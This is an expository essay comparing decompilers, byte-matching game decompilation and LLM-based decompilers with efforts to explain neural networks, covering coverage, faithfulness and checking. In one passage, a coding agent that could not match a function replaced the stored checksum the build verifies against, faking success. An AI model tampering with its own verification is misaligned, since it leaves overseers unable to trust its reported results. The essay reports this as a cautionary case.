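# Automated reverse engineering and automated science as precedents for explaining neural networks

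## What a complete explanation of an artifact would be

Reverse engineering means working out how a made object functions from the object itself, without its designer's plans. Engineers do this with old software whose source code is lost, with malicious programs, and with chips that somebody may have tampered with. Software now does a good part of this work, and it also searches for formulas that fit scientific measurements, for mathematical proofs, and for the shapes of proteins. A younger field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks by their internal computation, and some of its researchers hope to automate that too. The older fields are precedents for judging whether machines can explain a complex artifact completely, though the answer depends heavily on what counts as an explanation.

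### A binary, a chip and a network

A binary is a program in the machine code that a processor runs. The file contains every instruction, and a standard tool can list them in assembly language, a readable line-by-line form of machine code. According to the notes in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, this step is easy, but understanding the assembly is hard, and program files are enormous. The variable names are usually gone. A reverse engineer has to decide which stretches of memory belong together as one variable and then work out what that variable stands for, as Olah points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022).

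An analyst starts with less when the artifact is a chip. They may have to grind it down, photograph its layers and trace the wires to obtain a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. The analyst's position is then much like it was with the binary, because they know every gate but have no labels showing which few hundred form an adder, or which wire carries the result of a password check.

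Researchers who have a trained neural network's files can see everything in it from the outset. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that these researchers have the network's design, every number in it, and its output for any input they try, and that they can change any internal value and repeat the experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. Yet researchers mostly cannot say how the network does what it does. People choose its learning procedure, but knowing the procedure isn't enough to know what the network has learned.

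The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information: what it computes and why, which algorithm and representations it uses, and how it is physically implemented. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply his scheme to neural networks, but it fits all three objects. The physical level can be observed directly, or after enough grinding and photography, so an explanation has to supply the other two.

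### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are the numbers that training has set, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. Its *activations* are the numbers that it computes from one particular input on the way to an output. One common kind of layer takes a list of activations $h$ and computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

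where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are further learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as one that turns every negative number into zero. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total that later layers read. Studying activations requires running the network. Studying weights alone does not, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes that task as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation.

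A neuron (one position in a layer's list of activations) is a convenient unit of explanation when it represents a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue", near zero elsewhere, and able to push the output towards or away from blue things when an experimenter turns it up or down. Many neurons instead respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for *features*, properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction across many neurons. Barez and colleagues require that a candidate feature's activation predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the activation change the behaviour that goes with the concept. The definition is not settled. Olah objects to limiting features to properties that a person can articulate, since that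 excludes any feature humans do not understand, and prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be broken.

A *circuit* is a connected set of network components that carries out one computation. Suppose a text contains the sequence A B C and later repeats A B. A small transformer can then predict C using two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The first head writes information about each token (a word or piece of a word) into the next position. The second head, operating at the second B, locates a position marked as following a B, which contains C, and raises the probability of C as the next token.

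Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of posts in 2020 and 2021, according to *Mechanistic?* (2024), which also observes that many authors now use it for any inspection of a model's internals. The original ambition was larger. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers either break the network into components and ask what each does, or start with a concept that the network might use and look for components that match. Only the first approach could in principle account for everything, because the second can find only concepts that someone thought to propose.

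A full account would matter for safety because behavioural tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot establish that none exists, and because a model's outputs may show no sign of deception. Some researchers expect that machines will have to produce the account, for two reasons. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that human expertise is already a bottleneck, and *Opening the AI black box* (2024) questions whether the manual effort that worked on small models will scale to large ones.

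### Four products, and a program of four lines

Researchers rarely specify what they want from interpreting a network, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) complains, and this leaves it unclear what a valid explanation would be. At least four different products go by the name. A very small program is enough to tell them apart. It takes a year from 1 to 9999 and returns whether that year is a leap year:

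```
a = (year % 4 == 0)
b = (year % 25 != 0)
c = (year % 16 == 0)
return a and (b or c)
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after division, so `a` is true when the year is divisible by 4. The program agrees with the calendar rule for every year. Under that rule, leap years are the years divisible by 4, except century years that are not divisible by 400.

*Prediction* is a correct statement of what a system will do, with or without an account of why. Someone who has watched the program answer "leap" for 2016, 2020 and 2024 can say that it will do so for 2028, and be right, while knowing nothing of its insides. (The same person would get 2100 wrong.)

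A *reconstruction* is a second artifact that behaves like the first. For example, a table of the program's answers for all 9,999 years can replace the program. The table yields predictions, since anyone can look up a year, but it contains no divisibility tests, so it gives no account of how the program works. There is also no guarantee that the table matches the program until someone has checked every row against it.

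A *mechanistic account* describes the parts of a system and how they produce its behaviour. An analyst might establish that the program runs three remainder tests, and that `a` and at least one of `b` and `c` must succeed, before reading off the numbers 4, 25 and 16. This partial account is true, and it describes the mechanism, which the table doesn't. But without the numbers, nobody could use it to work out the answer for any year or build a working copy.

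*Certification* is a guarantee that a stated property holds for every allowed input. For example, a verification tool could prove that the program always stops and returns either true or false. This proof covers every year, but it doesn't show which answer the program returns for any given year.

Once the three numbers are filled in, the mechanistic account of this program is enough to predict its output for any year, write a copy of it and prove its properties. This is possible because the program is small. In an artifact with billions of parts, the behaviour of the whole can be hard to work out even from a true description of every part. Researchers are in roughly this position with neural networks, because they know the arithmetic but have difficulty working out the network's behaviour from it.

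### Coverage and faithfulness

*Coverage* is the share of an artifact, or of its behaviour, that an explanation accounts for. These two shares can differ widely. For example, the explanation "the program checks whether 4 divides the year" mentions only one of the program's three tests, but it gives the right answer for 9,924 of the 9,999 years (99.25 per cent). All 75 failures are century years, such as 1900 and 2100. None falls between 1901 and 2099, so someone who tested only years in that range would find no errors.

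*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a completeness test that works on the same principle. The test replaces every internal variable that the explanation leaves out with values drawn from some baseline. If the behaviour survives, the explanation is approximately complete for that behaviour under the interventions tried. If `b` and `c` were frozen at their 2023 values, the program here would still be right 99.25 per cent of the time. The paper warns that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs, as an explanation without `b` and `c` would here.

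For networks, Barez and colleagues propose several measures, among them

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(S,B)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\big[\mathbb{1}(|s(S,x)|\ge\tau)\big].$$

Here $S$ is a set of components, $B$ is the behaviour under study, represented by a collection of inputs, $s(S,x)$ is the change in performance on input $x$ when an experimenter overwrites those components, and $\tau$ is the smallest change worth counting. The formula gives the fraction of inputs on which overwriting the components changes performance by at least $\tau$. If the components are `b` and `c`, frozen as before, that fraction is 0.75 per cent, even though they are the whole reason the program gets 1900 right.

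An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the artifact computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation and the model to produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate steps to agree too, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. The calendar rule is fully behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because the program never tests whether the year is divisible by 100 or 400. For 2032, `c` is true because 16 divides the year, while a test for divisibility by 400 would be false, yet the program and the rule give the same answer. An engineer who relied on the calendar rule to change how the code treats centuries would look for the number 100 and not find it.

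### Who or what checks

A *checker* is an independent procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed explanation, such as a compiler, a test suite or the kernel of a proof assistant (the small core program that verifies each step of a formal proof). What a checker accepts depends on what it compares. If it compares only outputs, a match for all 9,999 years would certify the table as a reconstruction, but it would also lead the checker to accept the calendar rule as an account of the mechanism without testing the mechanism. Checking a mechanism requires intervening on it. Barez and colleagues describe the standard pair of experiments on networks. The first knocks out the supposed circuit and measures how much of the behaviour disappears, and the second knocks out everything else and measures how much remains.

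Checking becomes more necessary as machines take over the research. According to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk summary published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the bottleneck used to be running experiments, but in 2025 it was reviewing and trusting the AI agents that run them.

*Ground truth* is the known right answer to compare a recovered explanation with. Someone who compiles a program and then tries to recover its source from the binary has the ground truth, because they still have the original source. A chip's designer has it too, but may not share it. No file contains the ground truth for an ordinary trained network, so researchers instead use interventions, networks they have built to implement a known algorithm, or earlier researchers' explanations, which may themselves be wrong or incomplete.

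How much checking a claim needs also depends on its scope. *Targeted analysis* looks for one kind of thing in an artifact and ignores the rest. It might look for a security flaw or a malicious circuit, or check how a program treats the year 2100, which a single run settles. *Exhaustive analysis* is meant to account for every part. Finding a flaw proves that it exists, but a targeted search that finds nothing proves little unless the method rules out the flaw for every input. Interpretability researchers disagree about which of the two kinds of analysis their field should attempt.

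### Explanations that nobody can read

The table of 9,999 answers passes a strict checker, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that a good scientific explanation answers a why-question and compresses observations by exploiting their regularities. Four lines of code that replace the 9,999 rows do this. Compression alone is not enough, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

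A person may not be able to understand an explanation that a machine can produce and check. Barez and colleagues therefore score human interpretability separately, for instance by how much better people predict a model's behaviour with the explanation than without it. They also allow that a network may use concepts that people have no words for. A contrary conjecture, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They regard it as a precondition for the field's success.

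Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for understanding networks fully but concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. A commenter on the essay doubts that the goal makes sense for a human being. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about the system, the commenter argues, it is out of reach, because the system has absorbed more detail about the world than a person can hold. Letting the person look up the relevant part of the network for each question does not help much, since to be sure of an answer they must also know that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. This is a good objection to the idea that one person could understand the whole network. It is weaker against an explanation that machines assemble and check and that people consult piece by piece, but such an explanation depends heavily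 on the checker being reliable.

For each precedent, from decompilers to protein prediction, we can ask which of the four products the method delivered, how much of the object it covered, and how the result was checked. The table of leap years is a reconstruction that covers all of the behaviour and none of the steps, and it was checked by comparing outputs on every possible input. Most real artifacts have too many possible inputs to be checked this way.

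## How decompilers turn machine code back into source

A decompiler turns a binary into readable source-like code. Maurice Halstead worked on one in the 1960s, and in the 1990s Cifuentes and colleagues organised the job into stages modelled on those of a compiler (Abusabha and Hwang, *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, 2026). The commercial tool Hex-Rays and the free tools Ghidra and angr still work in roughly this way. Analysts use them to examine malicious programs, find security flaws and move old software to new machines.

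### What a compiler does to a short function

Written in C, a language common in operating systems and older games, the leap-year program looks like this:

```c
/* true for leap years */
bool is_leap(unsigned year) {
    bool a = (year % 4 == 0);
    bool b = (year % 25 != 0);
    bool c = (year % 16 == 0);
    return a && (b || c);
}
```

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular processor. With optimisations on, a compiler for ordinary PCs could reduce the function to eleven instructions. The function receives the year in `edi` and returns the answer in `eax`, both of which are registers, small storage slots inside the processor.

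```
      test  edi, 3            ; look at the last two bits
      jne   no                ; not divisible by 4
      imul  eax, edi, 0xC28F5C29
      cmp   eax, 0x0A3D70A3
      ja    yes               ; not divisible by 25
      test  edi, 15           ; look at the last four bits
      jne   no                ; not divisible by 16
yes:  mov   eax, 1
      ret
no:   xor   eax, eax          ; set eax to zero
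      ret
```

The labels and the remarks after the semicolons are for the reader, and the binary contains neither. Division is slow, so the compiler has replaced division by 25 with a multiplication. The register has 32 bits, so products wrap round at $2^{32}$, and

$$25 \times 3{,}264{,}175{,}145 \equiv 1 \pmod{2^{32}}.$$

The long number is `0xC28F5C29` written in decimal. Multiplying it by a multiple of 25 therefore gives that multiple divided by 25, so 1900 becomes 76. A year that isn't a multiple of 25 becomes a number above 171,798,691, the largest quotient possible in 32 bits. For example, 2004 becomes 171,798,772.

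Compilation has removed the comment, the function's name and the variables `a`, `b` and `c`. It has also removed the type `bool`, because a register holds only bits, and the number 25 no longer appears. The behaviour is unchanged. In larger programs, compilers also copy small functions into the functions that call them (*inlining*), which erases the boundary between them, and turn every loop and branch into jumps.

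### From bytes to instructions

A decompiler first separates code from data and decodes the code into a list of instructions, a step called *disassembly*. PC instructions vary in length, and a file mixes them with tables, text and padding, so a tool that starts at the wrong byte decodes the wrong instructions. The multiplication above consists of the six bytes `69 C7 29 5C 8F C2`. The last four are also a valid instruction on their own, which subtracts the value in a register from a value in memory.

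*Linear sweep* reads straight through the file and decodes everything, so it misses little but sometimes mistakes data for code. *Recursive descent* starts at a known entry point and follows the jumps and calls. Nearly everything it returns is real code, but it misses any code it can't find a path to. Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, tested both kinds of tool on 3,788 Linux and Windows binaries. They had compiled these themselves with GCC, LLVM and Visual Studio, so they had the ground truth. Recursive descent alone missed 49.35 per cent of the code on average. The tools recover much of the missed code with rules of thumb, such as searching the gaps for byte patterns common at the start of functions.

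The table shows the average percentage of true instructions that some of the tools recovered from the Linux binaries with those rules of thumb switched on. The label -O0 means no optimisation, -O2 means the usual level, and -O3 means a more aggressive one.

| Tool | -O0 | -O2 | -O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| objdump (linear sweep) | 99.99 | 99.94 | 99.95 |
| IDA Pro 7.4 (commercial) | 99.99 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
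| Ghidra 9.0.4 | 99.65 | 94.90 | 93.63 |
| radare2 4.4.0 | 87.92 | 78.80 | 75.32 |

On average, at least 99.9 per cent of each tool's output on these binaries was correct, but results for some programs were much worse. Ghidra recovered only 51 per cent of the instructions in its worst program at -O2. About 15 per cent of objdump's output was wrong for OpenSSL, an encryption library with a lot of data in its assembly files. The tools date from 2014 to 2020, and the test set excluded obfuscated programs, whose code is deliberately scrambled.

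Optimisation hurts recursive tools because it changes the patterns at the start of functions. The effect was smaller in *On the Generation of Disassembly Ground Truth and the Evaluation of Disassemblers* (2020), where each of four disassemblers had an average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, that stayed within 0.05 across six optimisation levels. Newer tools still make errors. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025) found errors in every recursive-descent tool it tested on a standard set of programs, and more programs had errors at -O3 than at -O0.

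Even a very small error rate can ruin a result. Editing and rebuilding a binary requires knowing which of its numbers are addresses, since those have to change when code moves. *Datalog Disassembly* (2019) tested a tool for this, Ddisasm, on 69 benchmark programs. When the programs were compiled with GCC 5.5, Ddisasm made no mistakes in about 1.09 million references across six optimisation settings. With GCC 7.1 at -O2, it missed one of 130,253 references, and one rebuilt program was broken.

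### From instructions to C

The next step, *lifting*, translates the instructions into a simpler intermediate language that makes every effect explicit. In the example, `test` sets a hidden one-bit flag and `jne` reads it. Lifting turns the pair into something like "if `edi & 3` is not zero, go to `no`". Ghidra and Hex-Rays each have their own intermediate language, and all later analysis uses it, so the same analysis can work for many processors. If the lifter translates an instruction wrongly or incompletely, the error carries into every later step.

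*Control-flow recovery* turns the lifted code into a graph. Each node is a run of instructions without a jump in or out of the middle, and each arrow points to a node that could run next. The leap-year function has five nodes and six arrows. This step fails mostly at jumps whose destination the program computes while running, as it does to choose from a long list of cases, and no method can resolve all of these. Tools can also fail to recognise a function that never returns. They then keep decoding after the call, where there may be no code. Pang and colleagues traced 65.4 per cent of Ghidra's false instructions to this mistake.

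The decompiler then finds variables and types. It follows each value from where the program writes it to where the program reads it, and merges the registers and memory slots that hold the same value into one variable. It infers types from how the program uses values, so a value used as an address is probably a pointer. In the example, `ja` is the jump for comparing unsigned numbers, which suggests that the year can't be negative. Such evidence is often incomplete, particularly for records with several fields and after heavy optimisation.

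*Structuring* turns the control-flow graph into nested loops and branches. The older method matches parts of the graph against known shapes and collapses them one by one. When nothing matches, the Phoenix decompiler removes an arrow, carries on, and later writes the arrow back as a `goto`, a jump to another line. Its successor DREAM avoids most gotos by rewriting the conditions. But removing every goto isn't necessarily right, since it can produce duplicated code or very deep nesting. SAILR, a method built on angr, looks for jumps that the compiler's optimisations introduced and undoes only those.

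The last step prints the result as text. For the leap-year function, a good result would be:

```c
uint32_t sub_401130(uint32_t arg1) {
    if ((arg1 & 3) == 0 &&
        (arg1 * 0xC28F5C29 > 0x0A3D70A3 || (arg1 & 15) == 0))
        return 1;
    return 0;
}
```

This is correct for every year, but a reader would need some number theory to see that the second line of the condition tests for divisibility by 25. Some decompilers have lists of such compiler idioms and can restore `arg1 % 25 != 0`. Researchers used to write these lists by hand. PIdARCI, which Abusabha and Hwang describe, builds them by compiling many small templates with different constants, compilers and settings, then grouping the resulting instruction sequences.

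Decompilers leave recognisable marks where they couldn't resolve something. The name `sub_401130` contains only the function's address, and `arg1` gives only the argument's position. A `goto` often marks a part of the control-flow graph that the tool failed to structure. A `void *` points to something of unknown type, and *SCRIBE* (2026) reports that Ghidra also prints types that don't exist in C, such as `int7`. These marks show an analyst where to look, but decompilers don't mark their wrong guesses.

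### How often the output is correct

The easiest way to check a decompiler's output is to see whether it compiles. According to *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), Cao and colleagues found in 2024 that 30 to 50 per cent of Hex-Rays output compiled, compared with less than 6 per cent for other decompilers. Many of the failures are due to syntax. After SCRIBE's automatic repairs, 84.1 per cent of Hex-Rays output and 49.4 per cent of Ghidra output compiled.

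Decompiled code that compiles can still be wrong. The tool D-Helix converts the original function and the recompiled one into formulas and compares what they return. According to *DeCompCert* (2026), it found errors in 4,515 of about 93,000 functions decompiled by Ghidra and angr, or just under 5 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because D-Helix can only check output that compiles and, as Abusabha and Hwang point out, may miss effects other than the return value.

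Readable output isn't necessarily correct. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) gives an example in which angr's version of a function looks clean and Ghidra's looks awkward, but only Ghidra's returns the right value. angr's version declares every parameter as unsigned, so it treats the bits that represent −1 in the original as 4,294,967,295. An analyst judging by appearance would probably choose angr's. Dramko and colleagues compared the output of four decompilers with the original source and sorted the defects into 15 main categories. Some are errors, while others only make the code harder to read.

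### Matching decompilation

Volunteers who reconstruct old video games use a much stricter check. In *matching decompilation*, their C code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the game's, using the original compiler and settings. Lewis's *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* gives a small example from the racing game *Snowboard Kids 2*. Eleven instructions read a number, replace it with 4 if it is less than 4, and pass it to another function. Lewis's seven lines of C compile to the same instructions in the same order, using the same registers. Volunteers usually write a version, compile it, look at the differences and try again until it matches.

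Decompiling a game used to take years. The decompilation of *GoldenEye 007* began in November 2016 and finished in August 2026, when all 208 files were complete, according to Ernicke's *Mission erfüllt*. *Majora's Mask* took from March 2021 to December 2024 (Nintendo Life, 2024).

Lewis began decompiling *Snowboard Kids 2* in September 2024. A chart described by Willison (2025) shows the matched share of the code rising from 20 to 25 per cent between early September and mid-November 2025, then reaching 45 per cent by 2 December. In between, Lewis had started running a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude, in an unattended loop. A script chose the function that looked easiest, and Claude wrote C for it, compiled it, compared the result and tried again. Its instructions were to give up after about ten attempts without progress. Lewis estimated in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation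 with Claude* that Claude would be able to decompile roughly 79 per cent of the functions.

The loop slowed at 58 per cent. Lewis then gave Claude functions similar to ones already matched, with those matches as examples, which raised the share to about 75 per cent before progress stalled again. Large functions, graphics code and matrix arithmetic stayed unmatched longest. For months, neither Lewis nor Claude could match an inverse square root function of only 86 instructions. The project reached 100 per cent a little under two years after it began. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis credits newer models with much of the speed but says the community helped more than any model. He singles out four people for thanks, especially for their work on the last ten functions.

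The agent must not be able to change the check used to verify its work. *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* describes a case in which Claude couldn't match one function and replaced the stored checksum, a short value computed from the original game. The build compares its own output against this checksum. Lewis had to discard everything done after that point, and then added a rule that blocks changes to the checksum.

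A larger project decompiled *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. It started in July 2020 and reached 100 per cent in September 2026, and its C code now compiles to a file identical to the original 3.88-megabyte program, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Super Smash Bros Melee gets fully decompiled after over six years*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped with the last part of the work. A community developer quoted by Playground.ru in *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали* claims that Astra solved in a day problems that specialists had worked on for months.

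The project's author says that agents running almost continuously on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 decompiled a debug version of *Resident Evil 4* in less than a week in 2026. The agents had an unusual advantage because a file with the original function names had survived. Playground.ru, in *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей*, also reports that the code contains 782 markers, some of them empty pieces of assembly, that serve only to make the compiler produce the right bytes.

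### Why a match is not yet an account

A byte-identical match is a full reconstruction of the code, though not of the graphics and sound, which most projects copy from the original. Identical programs behave identically on every input, so testing each input is unnecessary. Comparing the bytes takes very little time and can't miss a difference.

Even so, the match guarantees almost nothing about how well the source explains the program. C allows a programmer to insert assembly directly, so a file containing only the original instructions would pass, which Lewis mentions as the extreme case. Ordinary C is also ambiguous, since `year % 4 == 0` and `(year & 3) == 0` normally compile to the same instruction when the year is unsigned. Variable names don't affect the bytes, so the comparison can't distinguish a function with clear names from one that calls everything `arg1` or uses misleading names.

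When the decompilation of *Super Mario Galaxy* reached 100 per cent in September 2026, Gaming Reinvented's *Super Mario Galaxy 100% Decompiled* (2026) concluded that people now understand the entire game. Lewis is more careful about *Snowboard Kids 2*, where many functions still have generated names and many data structures need cleaning up. In the small example above, the C code shows that the number can't go below 4 but not why. To find out, someone has to read the functions that call this code and work out what the number counts. Lewis also thinks an ugly match, full of gotos and raw address arithmetic, is little better than the assembly for anyone who wants to understand the game.

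A match does make that later work much easier. While documenting the code that handles cheats, Lewis found a cheat code that nobody had known about. The *Resident Evil 4* source revealed the exact formula behind the game's hidden difficulty adjustment, which players had tried to work out for 20 years. Both findings are parts of a mechanistic account, and people or agents got them by reading the source. The byte comparison neither requires nor checks that reading. DeCompCert, a decompiler that comes with a mathematical proof, has the same limit. It certifies that one reconstruction is equivalent to the binary, but doesn't claim to recover the original source.

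### What the tools depend on

Decompilation depends on conditions that took decades to establish. A processor family's instruction set has to stay largely fixed so that old programs keep running, which means one disassembler can work on every program for that family. Compilers are few and well known. Lewis identified the compiler used for *Snowboard Kids 2*, probably GCC 2.7.2, partly by trying versions and settings. The game's date ruled out most candidates. Without the right compiler, a byte match may be impossible, and the *Resident Evil 4* agents first had to rebuild a version of GCC from 1999.

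Programs also share a lot of code. Hex-Rays uses a collection of signatures called FLIRT to recognise standard library functions and print their names, so analysts don't have to keep working out how a program copies text. Recognising a function also helps explain the variables passed to it. For example, if a program passes two variables to `strcpy`, one is the source of the text and the other is the destination. The volunteers have also built their own tools, including Splat, which divides a game's file into parts; m2c, which writes a first draft in C; and asm-differ, which shows where two versions of the assembly differ.

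The work gets harder when one of these supports is missing. *Snowboard Kids 2* draws its graphics with a library that Nintendo supplied, so Lewis could give Claude a reference for its commands. But some studios wrote their own code for the Nintendo 64's graphics chip, and anyone decompiling their games has to reverse engineer that code too.

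## What language models changed in decompilation

Conventional decompilers make many of their failures visible, for instance through placeholder types such as Ghidra's `undefined4`. Large language models produce C that looks as if a programmer wrote it. Given the leap-year function, such a model might recognise its purpose, name it `is_leap_year` and write the textbook rule, which tests divisibility by 4, 100 and 400. That version would be correct for every year and much easier to read than a multiplication by `0xC28F5C29`.

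But if the original programmer had left out the test for 16, the program would treat 2000 as an ordinary year. A model that recognised the program's purpose could still write the same textbook rule, and an analyst looking for the bug would then not find it in the decompiled code.

### Two designs and their training

*End-to-end* models translate assembly directly into C. *Refinement* models rewrite the output of a conventional decompiler. Ghidra or Hex-Rays still disassembles the binary and recovers its control flow, and the model supplies names, types and tidier structure. *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classifies 18 published methods and reports that LLM4Decompile exists in both forms. It also finds that refinement makes it easier to move between processors, because a decompiler's output has much the same form whichever processor the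 binary was for.

The developers of LLM4Decompile started from a model that could already write code and trained it further on pairs of an input $x$, such as Ghidra's output, and the original source, a sequence of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

$$-(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_n),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token $y_t$ after seeing the input and the earlier tokens. Misjudging a constant costs no more than misjudging a variable's name, although only the constant affects what the function computes.

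SK2Decompile, a refinement model, also learns from rewards for complete outputs. In its first phase it writes code with placeholder names. The reward is 0 if this code doesn't compile, and otherwise

$$1 + \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ is the set of placeholders in the output and $B$ the set in the target. An output that shares three of four placeholders with the target therefore earns 1.75. A second phase rewards names that resemble the original ones. As Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, point out, neither LLM4Decompile's training nor SK2Decompile's tests whether the function behaves like the original on new inputs.

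DeGPT makes smaller changes and needs no special training. It prompts a general-purpose model to choose among simplifying the structure, adding comments and renaming variables, and then to propose edits. A separate check accepts or rejects each edit.

### How wrong code passes the tests

Researchers usually judge these systems by whether the output compiles and whether it passes the benchmark's tests. Kohli and colleagues found that compiling a function on its own can hide a wrong parameter list, which would stop the rest of the program from calling the function properly. The tests are often few and similar to each other.

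Liu and colleagues give an example from ExeBench, a collection of C functions widely used for these evaluations. The function `decode6` converts an index into a position on a grid, whose columns it groups into bands of six with a narrower band at the end. With the variables renamed, it works like this:

```c
cols = 6;
band = index / (height * 6);
last = (width - 4) / 6;
if (band >= last) {          /* the final, narrower band */
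    band = last;
    cols = width - last * 6;
}
rest = index - band * height * 6;
*x = band * 6 + rest % cols;
*y = height - 1 - rest / cols;
```

With width 16 and height 8, a full band has 6 × 8 = 48 cells. Two full bands hold 96, so index 100 is in the final band, which starts at column 12 and is four columns wide. The offset within that band is 100 − 96 = 4, which gives $x = 12 + (4 \bmod 4) = 12$ and $y = 7 - 4/4 = 6$.

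SK2Decompile's version uses one variable for both the fixed number 6 and the width of the current band. In the final band the variable changes to 4, so the later lines use 4 where they should use 6. The remainder becomes $100 - 2 \times 8 \times 4 = 36$ instead of 4, and the code returns $x = 2 \times 4 + (36 \bmod 4) = 8$ and $y = 7 - 36/4 = -2$, a row that doesn't exist.

None of the ten supplied tests covers the final band, where the two numbers differ, so the code passes them all. LLM4Decompile's version also passes all ten, but it replaces a division with a multiplication that overflows on very large grids. On 100 generated inputs, SK2Decompile's code was correct on 70 and LLM4Decompile's on 66. The unedited output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays was correct on all 100.

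### Comparing behaviour on generated inputs

Liu and colleagues built a tool called Decompile-Diverge to find such errors. For each function, it writes a small driver program that passes inputs to the function. It then uses *fuzzing* (running a program on many generated inputs) to collect inputs that reach different parts of the original code. It compiles the decompiled version and runs it on the same inputs. A divergence is any difference in the return value, the bytes written or the program's global variables, or a new crash or endless loop.

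One study tested eight systems in nine configurations, along with raw Ghidra and Hex-Rays, on 3,089 functions. On the established benchmarks, 12,133 outputs passed every supplied test, but 4.9 per cent of them still behaved differently from the original code. Most of these returned a wrong result without crashing.

The differences were larger on 291 functions that came from real libraries on GitHub and had no supplied tests. The table gives percentages of those functions, except in the last column. That column covers 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities and gives the percentage whose crash disappeared after decompilation. DeGPT-Qwen is DeGPT running on a newer model, and GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose model not trained specifically for decompilation.

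| System | Compiled | Matched on all inputs | Compiled but diverged | Known crash gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75 | 74 | 1 | 0 |
| Hex-Rays | 81 | 78 | 3 | 1 |
| LLM4Decompile, refining Ghidra | 90 | 62 | 28 | 9 |
| DeGPT-Qwen, refining Ghidra | 74 | 69 | 5 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 80 | 71 | 9 | 3 |
| SK2Decompile, refining Hex-Rays | 41 | 32 | 9 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41 | 28 | 13 | 4 |
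| Nova, from assembly | 11 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

LLM4Decompile's output compiled most often, but it matched the original function's behaviour less often than Ghidra's did. Nearly a third of its output that compiled was wrong, compared with less than 2 per cent of Ghidra's. It produced a matching version of 42 functions that Ghidra had failed on, but failed on 77 that Ghidra had got right.

The crashes that disappeared matter most to a security analyst. LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 183 of the 287 vulnerable functions, and in 25 of those the input that crashed the original no longer caused a crash. An analyst who tested the recovered code instead of the binary would conclude that those 25 functions were safe. They make up 8.7 per cent of the full set (95 per cent confidence interval 6.0 to 12.5). Ghidra's output lost no crashes, although it compiled for only 30 per cent of the functions.

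The true divergence rates could be higher, because the comparison covers only the inputs that fuzzing generated. In the vulnerable functions, these inputs reached 74 per cent of the branches on average.

Successful compilation is still some evidence of quality. Yoda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation*, scored 19,625 decompilations of router programs on nine measures and found that outputs that compiled scored much higher overall. Part of the gap arises because outputs that fail to compile automatically get zero on one of the measures. But the compiling outputs also resembled the originals more closely in control flow and data structures, which that penalty doesn't affect. Still, they warn that code can pass its tests after losing details that matter for security, such as a check that a file opened successfully.

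### From placeholders to invented names

Hex-Rays might print `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)` for the four bytes that start 40 bytes after the address in `a1`. This is awkward, but it is all we can tell from the instruction. To turn it into something like `player->score`, a language model has to supply a record type and a field name, neither of which is in a binary stripped of its names. If the model gets the field's size or position wrong, the code may still compile but read the wrong bytes.

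Liu and colleagues compared the outputs with the original source and the decompiler's version to see what effect such additions had. Among compiled GitHub functions, 53 per cent of those with an introduced field, type or function call diverged, compared with 20 per cent of those without one. Harder functions might be more prone to both additions and errors, but the gap remained among functions of similar length. Most of the additions they inspected by hand were new names for real things, and about 12 per cent referred to things that didn't exist.

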